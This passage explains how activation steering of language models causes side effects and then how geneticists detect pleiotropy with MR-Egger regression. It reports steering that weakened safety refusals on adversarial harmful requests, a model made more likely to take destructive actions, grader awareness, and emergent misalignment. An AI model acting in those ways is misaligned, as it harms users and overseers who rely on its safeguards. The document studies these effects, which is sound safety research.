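The other methods gave a similar picture. Safety on adversarial requests fell in all 20 combinations of model and method, by 5 to 30 points. On plain harmful requests, the changes ranged from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 5. (Goyal and Daumé describe the worst adversarial result as a 55% drop because they divide the 30 points by the model's starting score of 55.)

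Steering mostly preserved general abilities, with one clear exception, a supervised vector that lowered Qwen's MMLU score by 29 points. The 7-point loss for Llama 3.1 8B in the table was not statistically significant. But each test had only 500 questions, so "largely preserved" is consistent with a loss of several points.

Including justified refusals in the training examples did little to preserve safety. Averaged over the four methods and four models, safety on adversarial requests fell by 16 points with these refusals and 19 points without them. Nearly all of that difference came from the supervised vectors, which also removed fewer needless refusals when trained with the justified ones.

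### Why plain requests don't reveal the problem

Goyal and Daumé looked for an explanation in the activations and found that adversarial versions of harmful requests lay closer to harmless requests than the plain versions did. A direction that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests may therefore also make it more willing to answer harmful ones that resemble them.

A side effect that is equally large on every request could produce the same results. Suppose a model refuses whenever an internal score is above 0. Plain harmful requests score about 8 and adversarial ones about 1, and steering lowers every score by 2. The model still refuses the plain requests, which now score about 6, but answers the adversarial ones, which score about −1. A test on plain requests would find perfect control specificity, even though steering lowered their scores by the same amount.

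The results loosely fit this account. Llama 3.2 3B was the safest on adversarial requests before steering and lost the least on average, but four models are too few to establish the pattern.

*Steering Externalities* reports that directions meant to improve truthfulness, reasoning or the formatting of structured output weakened safeguards. This is more surprising than the same effect from steering against refusal, which is closely related to safeguards. A developer may have no reason to suspect that formatting directions affect safety, and so may not test for it.

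### Trusting the wrong passage

In the second task, the model should follow a passage supplied with a question, even when the passage contradicts what the model learned in training. Goyal and Daumé steered towards this behavior, then checked whether the model still answered from memory when it had no passage or a distracting one. A distracting passage for a question about the 1994 college basketball champions might be a sentence about the 1996 champions.

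Accuracy on contradicting passages rose by 8 to 27 points. Without a passage, accuracy changed by between −7 and +5 points. With a distracting passage, accuracy fell by 10 to 25 points, and in Qwen it dropped from 25% to between 1% and 8%.

This failure may be vertical pleiotropy, since a model steered to rely more on its passages will also rely on passages that don't answer the question. If so, the developer would need to steer towards something narrower, such as relying on a passage only when it is relevant.

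### How far a model can be steered

The damage also depends on the dose. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, measured how much a behaviour can change before general abilities suffer. The experiment used four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), refusal and hallucination. Raj steered each behaviour both up and down, which gives 56 cases, in three steps:

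1. Compute directions from pairs of opposite answers, and pick the layer where steering changes the behaviour most.
2. At that layer, rule out any dose that might cost more than a permitted loss on MMLU, a science exam or a test of common sense. "Might" means that the lower end of the 95% confidence interval falls below the limit.
3. Choose the remaining dose with the largest effect on the behaviour, fix it, and test it on new questions.

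This produced 109 distinct operating points, each a combination of model, behaviour, layer and dose. The model chose between two answers, and the behavioural gain is the increase in the probability of the intended one. The mean gain was 0.124 on new questions and 0.125 on the data used to choose the doses.

Abilities held up less well on new questions:

| Permitted loss | Cases with a usable dose | Passed both tests on new questions |
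|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 (38%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 (73%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 (77%) |

When the permitted loss was 1 point, steering still changed the behaviour in 23 of the 24 cases, so nearly all the failures came from the ability tests. Some of those failures may be false alarms because, as Raj points out, the confidence intervals are wide enough for a direction to fail such a strict test without causing any real loss.

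The limits also protected only the abilities they covered. At the doses chosen for a 3-point limit, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 10.2 points on average, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6%. Each GSM8K test had only 64 problems, and only 14 of the 56 cases showed a clear fall individually, but the average across all 56 is stronger evidence of a decline.

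Goyal and Daumé found little change on GSM8K, possibly because they steered at a single token position, while Raj steered at every token of the answer. Solving a math problem takes many tokens, so steering at every one has more chances to cause a mistake.

### When the text itself falls apart

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) found much heavier losses. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from personality traits to impressions of famous scientists, and had another language model score the answers from 0 to 100. Coherence averaged 49.3, compared with about 88 when they asked for the behaviour in the prompt. Relevance to the question averaged 44.0, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompted models.

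As steering strength increased, the steered trait first became more pronounced and then faded, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. The averages cover all trials, at strengths from 1 to 20, so they may include many trials at strengths nobody would choose. They are better evidence of the damage from a badly chosen strength than of the damage steering unavoidably causes.

The results also depended on the kind of behaviour. Steering produced slightly stronger expression of personality traits than prompting did (90.8 against 87.9), but did far worse on public figures (51.4 against 89.1). Bas and Novak suggest that steering can strengthen a tendency the model already has but is poor at supplying facts, such as the details of Marie Curie's life.

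Developers who look only at a model's sycophancy score can also mistake broken text for successful steering. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026) reports that Mistral 7B wrote usable text at steering doses between −2.5 and 2.5, but at −6 and at 6 or more, at least 80% of its answers were empty, nearly empty or repetitive. A model that only repeats itself can't flatter the user, so its sycophancy score may fall.

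Raj found another gap between test scores and ordinary text. Steering directions for hallucination worked on multiple-choice questions but not when the models wrote free answers. Another language model rated hallucination in those answers on a scale from 0 to 4. The rating was 1.86 without steering and rose to about 2.08 whether the models were steered towards hallucination or away from it. Sycophancy steering transferred better, with a rating of 2.29 without steering, 1.35 with negative steering and 2.77 with positive steering.

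### What matched controls rule out

A behaviour might change simply because steering pushes the activations hard, whatever the direction. To check, Raj compared each learned direction with three sets of 20 control directions:

| Control | What it has in common with the learned direction | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Norm-matched | The size of the push | Any push this large would change the behaviour |
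| Label-shuffled | The size of the push and the example answers | The effect comes from the topic or format of the examples |
| Disruption-matched | How much it changes predictions on unrelated prompts | The effect is a by-product of disturbing the model's output |

For the label-shuffled control, Raj swapped the two answers in each pair with probability one half before averaging. The resulting direction came from the same text but no longer reflected which answer showed the behaviour. For the disruption-matched control, Raj adjusted the dose of a random direction until it changed the next-token probabilities on 48 unrelated prompts by about as much as the learned direction did.

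The mean gains were:

| Model | Learned direction | Norm-matched | Label-shuffled | Disruption-matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.168 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.014 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.088 | −0.001 | 0.003 | 0.000 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.163 | 0.002 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.081 | 0.000 | −0.011 | 0.001 |

The average effect of the control directions can be near zero even if each one changes a behaviour, for example if half raise it by 0.1 and half lower it by 0.1. A comparison with the most effective controls is therefore also useful. The learned direction's gain exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the norm-matched directions at 105 of the 109 operating points, of the disruption-matched ones at 92, and of the label-shuffled ones at 79. Shuffling probably leaves some directions that partly match the learned one by chance.

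These controls show that the effect depends on the direction, but a direction that passes all three can still have large side effects. The controls compare the effects of many directions on one behaviour, whereas specificity concerns the effects of one direction on many behaviours. In this invented example, the learned direction passes easily:

| | Change in sycophancy | Change in empathy |
|---|---|---|
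| Learned direction | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Average control direction | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The local linear account explains how this can happen. In a residual stream with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to almost any behaviour's gradient, so steering along it doesn't change sycophancy or empathy much. The learned direction lines up with sycophancy's gradient and may also line up with empathy's.

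Raj measured side effects in a separate experiment by steering each of the seven behaviours and scoring the other six. The average change, ignoring sign, was 0.036 at the most sensitive depth and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the others. These changes are small compared with the mean gain of 0.124, but the doses differed, and seven behaviours are far fewer than the 67 in the cross-effect matrices by Ong and colleagues.

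### Other directions that produce the same behaviour

Random directions are a weak comparison because they rarely align with anything the model uses. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) also steered with function vectors, which are directions computed from real tasks. These vectors come from the attention heads that most help a model pick up a task from examples in its prompt. The tasks were translating English into Spanish in a Llama model and changing verbs from present to past tense in a Qwen model.

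Each prompt contained ten examples with shuffled answers, so they no longer demonstrated the task. The steering had to restore the right answer. On the researchers' scale, 0 means no improvement and 1 is the improvement gained by copying in activations, at the steered layer and every later layer, from a prompt with the answers in the correct order.

In Llama, the function vector for the task scored 0.82, while four other directions of the same length scored between −0.32 and 0.09. In Qwen, the function vector for the task scored only 0.54. A random direction scored 0.18, but the three other directions scored higher than the function vector, between 0.61 and 0.67.

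Two of those three came from the difference between correct and shuffled prompts for the same task, so their success is not very surprising. The third was a function vector for a different task, so at this strength Qwen could evidently produce the right answer without a direction built for it. Comparing the function vector only with random directions would have made it look more selective than it was.

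Both function vectors were also very large. Qwen's was 77 times as long as the typical difference between the activations for a correct and a shuffled prompt, and Llama's was 26 times as long. When Shih and colleagues shrank them to that typical length, the scores fell to 0.007 and 0.017. Steering this far outside the usual range is a reason to check for side effects even when the direction is selective. The study covers one task and one layer per model, which the researchers chose because steering worked well there, so it can't show how often either pattern occurs.

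### The same bias score from different changes

A target score can also improve for the wrong reason. In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, Raedler, Li and colleagues (2025) steered models against social bias. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned models. Aggregate scores hid this difference.

In a hypothetical example, a model completes 100 sentences, and its bias score is the number of stereotyped completions divided by the total number of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped completions.

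| | Stereotyped | Anti-stereotyped | Unrelated | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 50 | 30 | 20 | 63% |
| Steering works as intended | 40 | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| Steering suppresses unrelated outputs | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50% |

Both kinds of steering bring the score to 50%, but in the last row the model produces as many stereotypes as before.

Raedler and colleagues hypothesise that fine-tuning concentrates activations in fewer directions, which makes unrelated behaviours harder to separate. The finding they are trying to explain matters in practice because most people use fine-tuned models.

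Good results on bias benchmarks also call for caution. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025) tuned eight steering vectors on one bias benchmark and reported average improvements of 12.8% on that benchmark, 8.3% on a second and 1% on a third. Those averages don't show which outputs changed.

### Evidence from larger models

Most of these measurements come from open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial models. The evidence from larger models is more limited, but it also shows side effects.

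*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that one method lowered Llama 3.3 70B's MMLU score by 16 points when used to steer the model towards honesty, but largely preserved its abilities when used to steer it towards compassion. The method intervenes only where activations fall on the wrong side of a boundary. For honesty, that boundary lay between honest and dishonest text, and neutral text fell on the dishonest side, so the method also steered answers that needed no correction.

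In Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), an early test on a commercial model, Durmus and colleagues steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 SAE features related to social bias and politics. For all 29 features, MMLU scores changed little at steering strengths between −5 and 5, but steering within that range still had side effects. Moving a feature for awareness of gender bias from one end of the range to the other raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, compared with 3.9% for a feature about immigration.

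Two other features, for neutrality and for considering several perspectives, reduced bias in all nine categories without much loss of accuracy. In a small comparison, prompting and steering had similar side effects. Goyal and Daumé left SAEs out of their own experiments because results with them had been mixed, but they cite work by O'Brien and colleagues, who used SAE features to steer refusal.

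OpenAI has used SAE features to study emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) linked the problem to features that represent personas. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, steering with one feature, which is most active on instructional text, reduced both misaligned and incoherent answers to below 1% in every affected model. Every other feature that reduced misalignment made the answers less coherent.

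In Anthropic's recent experiments, steering affected models' conduct as well as their test scores. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that steering Mythos 5 against grader awareness, its internal sense that something will score its work, changed how it communicated while coding. The researchers steered the model to learn what grader awareness does, so this change may be vertical pleiotropy, in which the awareness itself shapes how the model writes.

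Steering had a more worrying effect on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 4b*, a set of third-party notes on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, steering it towards positive emotions such as peacefulness made it more likely to take destructive actions, while steering it towards frustration or paranoia made it less likely to do so. The notes attribute this to positive emotions reducing deliberation and negative emotions increasing it. A developer who wanted a calmer model would probably not think to test whether it had become more destructive.

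## How do geneticists detect pleiotropy with MR-Egger regression?

Geneticists detect pleiotropy with MR-Egger regression by comparing many genetic variants that affect the same suspected cause. They plot each variant's effect on an outcome against its effect on the cause, then fit a straight line. If the line does not pass through the origin, the variants probably also affect the outcome by paths that bypass the cause, which is called horizontal pleiotropy. The method needs little more than these two effects for each variant, so in principle it could also work for steering directions. However, it relies on an assumption that can't be confirmed from those effects.

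### Genes as a natural experiment

People with high LDL cholesterol are more likely to have heart disease, but this doesn't prove that cholesterol causes it. A poor diet could raise cholesterol and also damage the heart in other ways. Epidemiologists call cholesterol the exposure, heart disease the outcome, and diet a confounder, meaning something that affects both.

A randomised trial deals with confounders by assigning treatments at random. Mendelian randomization relies on inheritance to do something similar. Each parent passes on one of their two copies of a gene at random, so carrying a variant that raises cholesterol should have little to do with diet. If carriers have more heart disease, cholesterol is a likely cause. The variant serves as an instrument, something that shifts a suspected cause and lets researchers estimate the cause's effect.

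Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mendelian Randomization Methods for Causal Inference*, list three assumptions that a valid instrument must meet:

1. Relevance: the variant is associated with the exposure.
2. Independence: the variant is not associated with any unmeasured confounder of the exposure and the outcome.
3. Exclusion restriction: the variant affects the outcome only through the exposure.

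Researchers can check only the first of these directly. The second can fail if, for example, a study mixes populations that differ in how common both the variant and the disease are.

Vertical pleiotropy doesn't break the third assumption, because it follows the path the method is meant to measure, but horizontal pleiotropy does. If a variant that raises cholesterol also separately raises blood pressure, carriers will have more heart disease than their cholesterol explains, and a researcher who doesn't know this will attribute the whole increase to cholesterol.

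### A line through the origin

For variant j, let γ_j be its effect on the exposure and Γ_j its total effect on the outcome. Let β be the causal effect of the exposure on the outcome, which is what the researcher wants to know. Then

Γ_j = α_j + βγ_j

where α_j is the variant's direct effect, meaning its effect on the outcome by any path that bypasses the exposure. A valid instrument has α_j = 0, so dividing Γ_j by γ_j gives β. This is the ratio estimate. With horizontal pleiotropy the ratio is β + α_j/γ_j, and the error is larger for weak variants because the same direct effect is divided by a smaller number.

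In this invented example, the true causal effect is 0.5 and every variant has a direct effect of 0.3.

| Variant | Effect on exposure | Effect on outcome | Ratio estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.3 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.8 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.3 | 0.575 |

All four ratios are too high, and the weakest variant has the worst one.

The standard way to combine them is the inverse-variance weighted (IVW) estimate, an average that gives more weight to the more precise ratios:

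IVW = Σ(γ_jΓ_j/σ_j²) ÷ Σ(γ_j²/σ_j²)

Here σ_j is the standard error of variant j's effect on the outcome. If the standard errors are equal, they cancel, and the example gives (0.8 + 2.6 + 5.4 + 9.2) ÷ (1 + 4 + 9 + 16) = 18 ÷ 30 = 0.6, which is a fifth too high. The IVW estimate is also the slope of the best-fitting line that passes through the origin. Forcing the line through the origin means assuming that a variant with no effect on the exposure has no effect on the outcome.

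### Freeing the intercept

MR-Egger drops that constraint and lets the data choose where the line crosses the vertical axis:

Γ_j = intercept + slope × γ_j

Bowden, Davey Smith and Burgess (2015), in *Mendelian randomization with invalid instruments*, adapted Egger's test from meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. Small studies often report larger effects than big ones, partly because small studies that find nothing tend to go unpublished. Egger's test looks for this pattern. MR-Egger regression treats each variant as a study and each weak variant as a small study.

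With equal standard errors, MR-Egger is an ordinary regression. The example's average exposure effect is 2.5 and its average outcome effect is 1.55.

- Slope = Σ(γ_j − 2.5)(Γ_j − 1.55) ÷ Σ(γ_j − 2.5)² = 2.5 ÷ 5 = 0.5
- Intercept = 1.55 − 0.5 × 2.5 = 0.3

Both answers are correct. The slope recovers the causal effect, and the intercept recovers the direct effect.

The slope measures how a variant's effect on the outcome changes with its effect on the exposure. *Interpreting findings from Mendelian randomization using the MR-Egger method* (Burgess and Thompson, 2017) describes this as looking for a dose–response relationship. If cholesterol causes heart disease, variants that raise cholesterol more should raise the risk of heart disease more. The intercept is the outcome effect that the line predicts for a variant with no effect on the exposure. Such an effect would have to bypass the exposure,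 so the intercept estimates the variants' average direct effect on the outcome.

An average can hide differences between the individual direct effects. The next table keeps the true causal effect at 0.5 and the exposure effects at 1, 2, 3 and 4, but changes the direct effects.

| Direct effects of the four variants | IVW | MR-Egger slope | MR-Egger intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
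| 0.3, −0.3, −0.3, 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

In the second row, every variant is pleiotropic, but the direct effects cancel out, which geneticists call balanced pleiotropy. The intercept is zero, and both methods estimate the causal effect correctly. The four ratio estimates still range from 0.35 to 0.80. In a large enough study, Cochran's Q, a standard test of whether estimates differ by more than chance, could detect that spread and so reveal the pleiotropy.

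In the third row, both methods are wrong, and a geneticist could not tell from the data because the outcome effects of 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4 are exactly what four valid instruments would produce if the true causal effect were 0.6.

### The InSIDE assumption

Researchers can't determine the causal effect from the data alone because there are more unknowns than equations. Four variants give four equations but five unknowns: the causal effect and each variant's direct effect. Yao and colleagues point out that more variants don't help, since each one adds both an equation and an unknown. Researchers therefore have to assume something about the direct effects.

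MR-Egger uses the InSIDE assumption (instrument strength independent of direct effect), under which a variant's direct effect is unrelated to how strongly it shifts the exposure. In a large enough study,

slope = β + cov(α, γ)/var(γ)

where cov is the covariance and var the variance across variants. InSIDE makes the second term zero. In the third row of the table, the direct effect grows by 0.1 for each unit of strength, so the term is 0.1 and the slope is 0.6 instead of 0.5.

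The InSIDE assumption tends to fail when variants act through a confounder. *Causal inference in health and disease*, a review of Mendelian randomization, gives the hypothetical example of a study of stress and heart disease in which some of the variants also influence smoking. If variants with larger effects on smoking also have larger effects on stress, strong instruments will have large direct effects on heart disease. Burgess and Thompson find it difficult to imagine how InSIDE could hold if several variants act through confounders.

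MR-Egger isn't clearly the safer choice in such cases. In 2015 simulations by Bowden and colleagues with a confounder and no true causal effect, IVW wrongly detected an effect at least 99% of the time, compared with 9–11% for MR-Egger. Later simulations cited by Burgess and Thompson showed the reverse when several variants acted through the same confounder. In *Misconceptions on the use of MR-Egger regression* (2017), Bowden writes that MR-Egger is especially likely to do worse than IVW when the average direct effect is near zero and the variants have similar strengths.

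Bowden responded to a proposal by Slob and colleagues to test InSIDE by using the IVW estimate to calculate each variant's direct effect. The four-variant example shows why this is circular. Subtracting 0.6 times the exposure effect from each outcome effect gives estimated direct effects of 0.2, 0.1, 0 and −0.1. These estimates fall as variant strength rises, even though the true direct effects are all 0.3 and InSIDE holds perfectly. Using the MR-Egger slope instead does not help, because regression residuals are always uncorrelated with the predictor. Bowden thinks a real test would need outside data.

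Hartwig, Davey Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The INSIDE assumption under all positive coding*, propose a partial test of InSIDE. If direct effects are fully independent of strength, the points should scatter equally around the line for weak and strong variants. Unequal scatter is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that InSIDE fails, because direct effects can vary more among strong variants without being larger on average. Equal scatter doesn't prove that InSIDE holds either. The data in the third row of the table, for example, would pass the test because the points don't scatter at all.

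A non-zero intercept can mean that the direct effects don't average to zero, that InSIDE fails, or both. At least some of the instruments are invalid in each case, so the intercept can be evidence of invalid instruments even when it is a poor estimate of the average direct effect.

### Measurement error and I²

The calculations so far treat the exposure effects as exact, but researchers only have estimates of them. Errors in these estimates shift the points horizontally and flatten the fitted line, so MR-Egger tends to underestimate any real effect of the exposure.

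Bowden, Del Greco and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing the suitability of summary data for two-sample Mendelian randomization analyses*, measure the problem with a version of the I² statistic:

Q = Σ(γ̂_j − γ̄)²/s_j²

I² = (Q − (L − 1)) ÷ Q

Here γ̂_j is variant j's estimated effect on the exposure, s_j is its standard error, γ̄ is the weighted average of the estimates and L is the number of variants. I² is roughly the share of the variation in these estimates that comes from true differences between variants rather than estimation error. The expected slope is about I² times the true effect. They advise caution when I² is below 0.9.

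Suppose each exposure effect in the example has a standard error of 0.5. Then Q = 5 ÷ 0.25 = 20 and I² = 17 ÷ 20 = 0.85. The estimated slope would average about 0.43 instead of 0.5. The fitted line would still pass close to the average point, so the intercept would rise from 0.3 to about 0.49 and overstate the pleiotropy.

The F-statistic, the usual measure of an instrument's strength, would not reveal this problem. It is the squared exposure effect divided by its squared standard error, and researchers generally look for a value of at least 10. The four variants have an average F-statistic of 30. This measures whether the exposure effects are large compared with their errors, as IVW requires, but MR-Egger requires the effects to differ from one another by more than their errors.

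In simulations with 25 variants, a true effect of 1 and balanced pleiotropy, the average slope was 0.95 when I² was 0.95 and 0.73 when I² was 0.75. At 0.75, the intercept test also gave a false positive in 10% of runs instead of the intended 5%. Bowden and colleagues corrected the slope with simulation extrapolation, which adds increasing amounts of artificial error, measures how the slope shrinks, and extrapolates back to no error. This raised the average slope from 0.73 to 0.95. For a weaker set of variants, with an I² of 0.40, it raised the slope from 0.35 to 0.57, still well below the true effect.

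They also applied the method to 57 variants for LDL cholesterol. The IVW estimate of cholesterol's effect on heart disease was 0.45 (in log odds per standard deviation of cholesterol), and the MR-Egger estimate was 0.63. I² was 0.97, so measurement error had little influence. The intercept was slightly negative (p = 0.03), which suggests that horizontal pleiotropy had made the IVW estimate too low.

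Researchers usually choose variants with large estimated effects on the exposure, but some of those estimates are large only by chance. This problem is called the winner's curse. *Correction for Weak IV Bias and Winner's Curse in Mendelian Randomization* (2025) proposes a modified MR-Egger estimate to address both the winner's curse and weak-instrument bias.

### Low power

Freeing the intercept makes the estimate less precise. With equal standard errors, the variance of the IVW estimate is proportional to 1 ÷ Σγ_j², and the variance of the MR-Egger slope to 1 ÷ Σ(γ_j − γ̄)². In the example these sums are 30 and 5, so for the same amount of scatter, MR-Egger's standard error is √6, or about 2.4, times as large. If all the variants were equally strong, the second sum would be zero and MR-Egger could not estimate a slope.

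The intercept test also often misses pleiotropy. Bowden and colleagues (2015) simulated studies in which the exposure had no effect, all the direct effects were positive and InSIDE held. With 25 variants, the test detected the pleiotropy in 9% of the smallest studies and 25% of the largest.

| Number of variants | 3 | 10 | 15 | 50 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept test detects the pleiotropy | 6% | 17% | 25% | 67% | 94% |
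| IVW reports a causal effect that isn't there | 13% | 58% | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| MR-Egger reports a causal effect that isn't there | 5% | 5% | 5% | 6% | 15% |

With 15 variants, IVW was wrong in most studies, and the intercept test failed to detect the pleiotropy in three-quarters of them. An intercept close to zero is therefore weak evidence against pleiotropy unless the study has many variants and the intercept's confidence interval is narrow. In the simulation in the last column, where the variants were individually weak, MR-Egger also started to produce false effects.

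One unusually strong variant can also dominate the regression. Adding a fifth variant with an exposure effect of 10 and an outcome effect of 1 would change the example's slope from 0.5 to about −0.02. Burgess and Thompson warn that this is a particular risk in studies of body mass index, because variants near the gene *FTO* have much larger effects than the rest. They recommend repeating the analysis, leaving out each variant in turn.

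### What happens with real data

In some studies, IVW and MR-Egger agree. Bowden and colleagues re-examined the effect of height on lung function using 180 variants. IVW gave an estimate of 0.59 and MR-Egger gave 0.60, with an intercept very close to zero (p = 0.75). MR-Egger's confidence interval was nearly twice as wide.

The methods disagreed in four analyses of heart disease. The first two come from the 2015 paper and the others from Burgess and Thompson. The table shows odds ratios, where 1 means no effect.

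| Exposure | IVW | MR-Egger | Intercept test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systolic blood pressure, per mmHg | 1.055 | 1.015 | not significant (p = 0.21) |
| Diastolic blood pressure, per mmHg | 1.087 | 0.976 | borderline (p = 0.054) |
| Urate in the blood, per standard deviation | 1.11 | 1.00 | significant |
| HDL cholesterol, per standard deviation | 0.78 | 0.99 | significant |

Randomised trials show that lowering blood pressure helps prevent heart disease, and the first two rows don't contradict this. Bowden and colleagues note that the wide MR-Egger intervals are consistent with the trials. They also suggest that the winner's curse, rather than pleiotropy, may have caused the apparent asymmetry between weak and strong variants.

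After allowing for pleiotropy, the MR-Egger estimates showed no clear effect of urate or HDL cholesterol. The evidence against IVW is stronger here because the intercept tests were significant, but the estimates near 1 are reliable only if the InSIDE assumption holds. Burgess and Thompson regard MR-Egger as a fallible check on a conventional analysis and think researchers adopted it "perhaps too rapidly".

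### The sign of each variant

A genetic variant usually comes in two versions, or alleles, and researchers have to choose which one to count. If each copy of the C allele raises the exposure by 0.243, each copy of the T allele lowers it by 0.243. Counting the other allele reverses the signs of both γ_j and Γ_j without changing the underlying biology.

IVW gives the same answer whichever allele is counted, because switching alleles reverses the sign of both effects and leaves their product unchanged. The MR-Egger answer can change. If the fourth point in the example moves from (4, 2.3) to (−4, −2.3), the slope changes from 0.5 to about 0.59 and the intercept from 0.3 to about 0.10. The switch also reverses the sign of that variant's direct effect, so the four direct effects become 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and −0.3. The only variant with a negative exposure effect now has the only negative direct effect,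 so the two effects are correlated across variants and InSIDE no longer holds.

The usual solution is to count whichever allele raises the exposure, which makes every γ_j positive. This gives everyone who analyses the same data the same answer, but that answer may be wrong. Lin, Pan and Pan (2022) compared this default with the signs in the original datasets for 48 pairs of risk factors and diseases in *A practical problem with Egger regression in Mendelian randomization*. MR-Egger found 7 significant effects with the default signs and 17 with the original ones. For fasting glucose and stroke, the estimated effect was −0.44 with the default signs (p = 0.047) and 0.17 with the original ones (p = 0.010).

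The 17 results aren't necessarily more accurate than the 7. Mixed signs spread the exposure effects more widely, which makes the slope more precise whether or not it is correct. In the example, switching the fourth variant's sign raises the sum of squares that determines precision from 5 to 29 but moves the slope away from the true value. The comparison does show that an arbitrary choice can reverse a conclusion. Lin and colleagues think that InSIDE, if it holds at all, probably holds only for some unknown set of signs. In that case, the default will usually give a biased estimate, and larger samples won't remove the bias.

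In *Getting to GRIPS with MR-Egger*, Dudbridge, Voller and colleagues (2025) also object that researchers could just as well choose signs that make all the direct effects positive. Unless pleiotropy is balanced, InSIDE generally can't hold under both conventions, and there is no biological reason to prefer one. Hartwig and colleagues, whose team includes Dudbridge, have since partly defended the default of making all exposure effects positive. Under this convention, the sign of a direct effect shows whether that variant's ratio estimate is too high or too low. InSIDE then means that stronger variants don't have direct effects that bias their ratios more in one direction than weaker variants do, and this meaning doesn't depend on the choice of allele. This interpretation clarifies the assumption but doesn't help researchers verify it.

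The intercept test is less vulnerable than the slope. Suppose the direct effects average zero and are independent of strength. They still average zero after switching alleles, as long as the choice of alleles doesn't depend on the direct effects. Dudbridge and colleagues conclude that the test keeps its intended false-positive rate. Switching alleles can still change the test's power and the size of the intercept.

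MR-GRIP is an alternative to MR-Egger that regresses γ_jΓ_j on γ_j². Neither quantity changes when a variant's signs are switched. In the four-variant example, an unweighted version gives a slope of about 0.56 whatever the signs. MR-GRIP replaces InSIDE with a different assumption, roughly that stronger variants have smaller direct effects. The direct effects in the example are constant, so they violate this assumption and the estimate is incorrect.

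### The weighted median

Another approach assumes that most of the evidence comes from valid instruments. If three variants have ratio estimates of 0.5 and a fourth has 2.0, the median is 0.5, and it stays there however extreme the fourth becomes. The weighted median gives more weight to more precise ratios. Bowden, Davey Smith and colleagues (2016), in *Consistent Estimation in Mendelian Randomization with Some Invalid Instruments*, showed that it approaches the true effect in large samples even if up to half of the weight belongs to invalid instruments. *Sensitivity Analyses for Robust Causal Inference from Mendelian Randomization Analyses* points out that half of the weight isn't the same as half of the variants, since a few precise variants can have most of the weight.

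The weighted median doesn't need InSIDE, and the signs of the variants don't matter because it uses only the ratios. But it isn't reliable when every variant is pleiotropic. In the four-variant example all the ratios are too high, so any median of them is also too high. MR-Egger allows every instrument to be invalid but restricts the pattern of direct effects. The weighted median doesn't restrict the pattern, but the invalid instruments must supply only a minority of the evidence, so agreement between the two methods is more reassuring than either result alone. In the data on urate and heart disease, the weighted median gave an odds ratio of 1.05, between the 1.11 from IVW and the 1.00 from MR-Egger.

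### Measuring the other path

If researchers suspect a particular horizontal path, they can measure it. Multivariable Mendelian randomization includes several exposures in one regression:

Γ_j = θ₁γ_1j + θ₂γ_2j + … + error

Here γ_1j and γ_2j are variant j's effects on the first and second exposures, and each θ is the effect of one exposure with the others held fixed. A variant can affect all of the exposures and still be a valid instrument, as long as it has no other path to the outcome. *Pleiotropy robust methods for multivariable Mendelian randomization* (Grant and Burgess, 2020) describes versions that also allow for unmeasured paths. One adds an intercept, as MR-Egger does, so it also requires the InSIDE assumption and a choice of signs for the variants' effects. The signs are harder to choose here, because making a variant's effect on one exposure positive may make its effect on another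 negative.

Grant and Burgess applied these methods to Alzheimer's disease with 213 variants. When they analyzed education alone, more education appeared to protect against the disease, with an effect of −0.59 in log odds per standard deviation (95% confidence interval −0.83 to −0.36). When they added intelligence and household income to the regression, the effect shrank to −0.24 (−0.92 to 0.43). The effect of intelligence hardly changed, from −0.42 alone to −0.47 in the joint regression. Education may protect people by raising their intelligence, which would be vertical pleiotropy. Or the variants may affect education and intelligence separately, with only intelligence affecting the disease, which would be horizontal pleiotropy. The regression can't distinguish between these explanations because education's effect would shrink in both cases once intelligence is held fixed.

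## Can an MR-Egger test show whether steering is specific?

An MR-Egger test could check an explanation of a side effect, but it can't show that steering is specific. It tests only for horizontal pleiotropy, and specific steering must also be free of vertical pleiotropy. Suppose steering a model to be polite also makes it agree with users' mistakes, purely because polite answers avoid contradiction. Every politeness direction would then have this side effect, even though it would pass a perfect test for horizontal pleiotropy.

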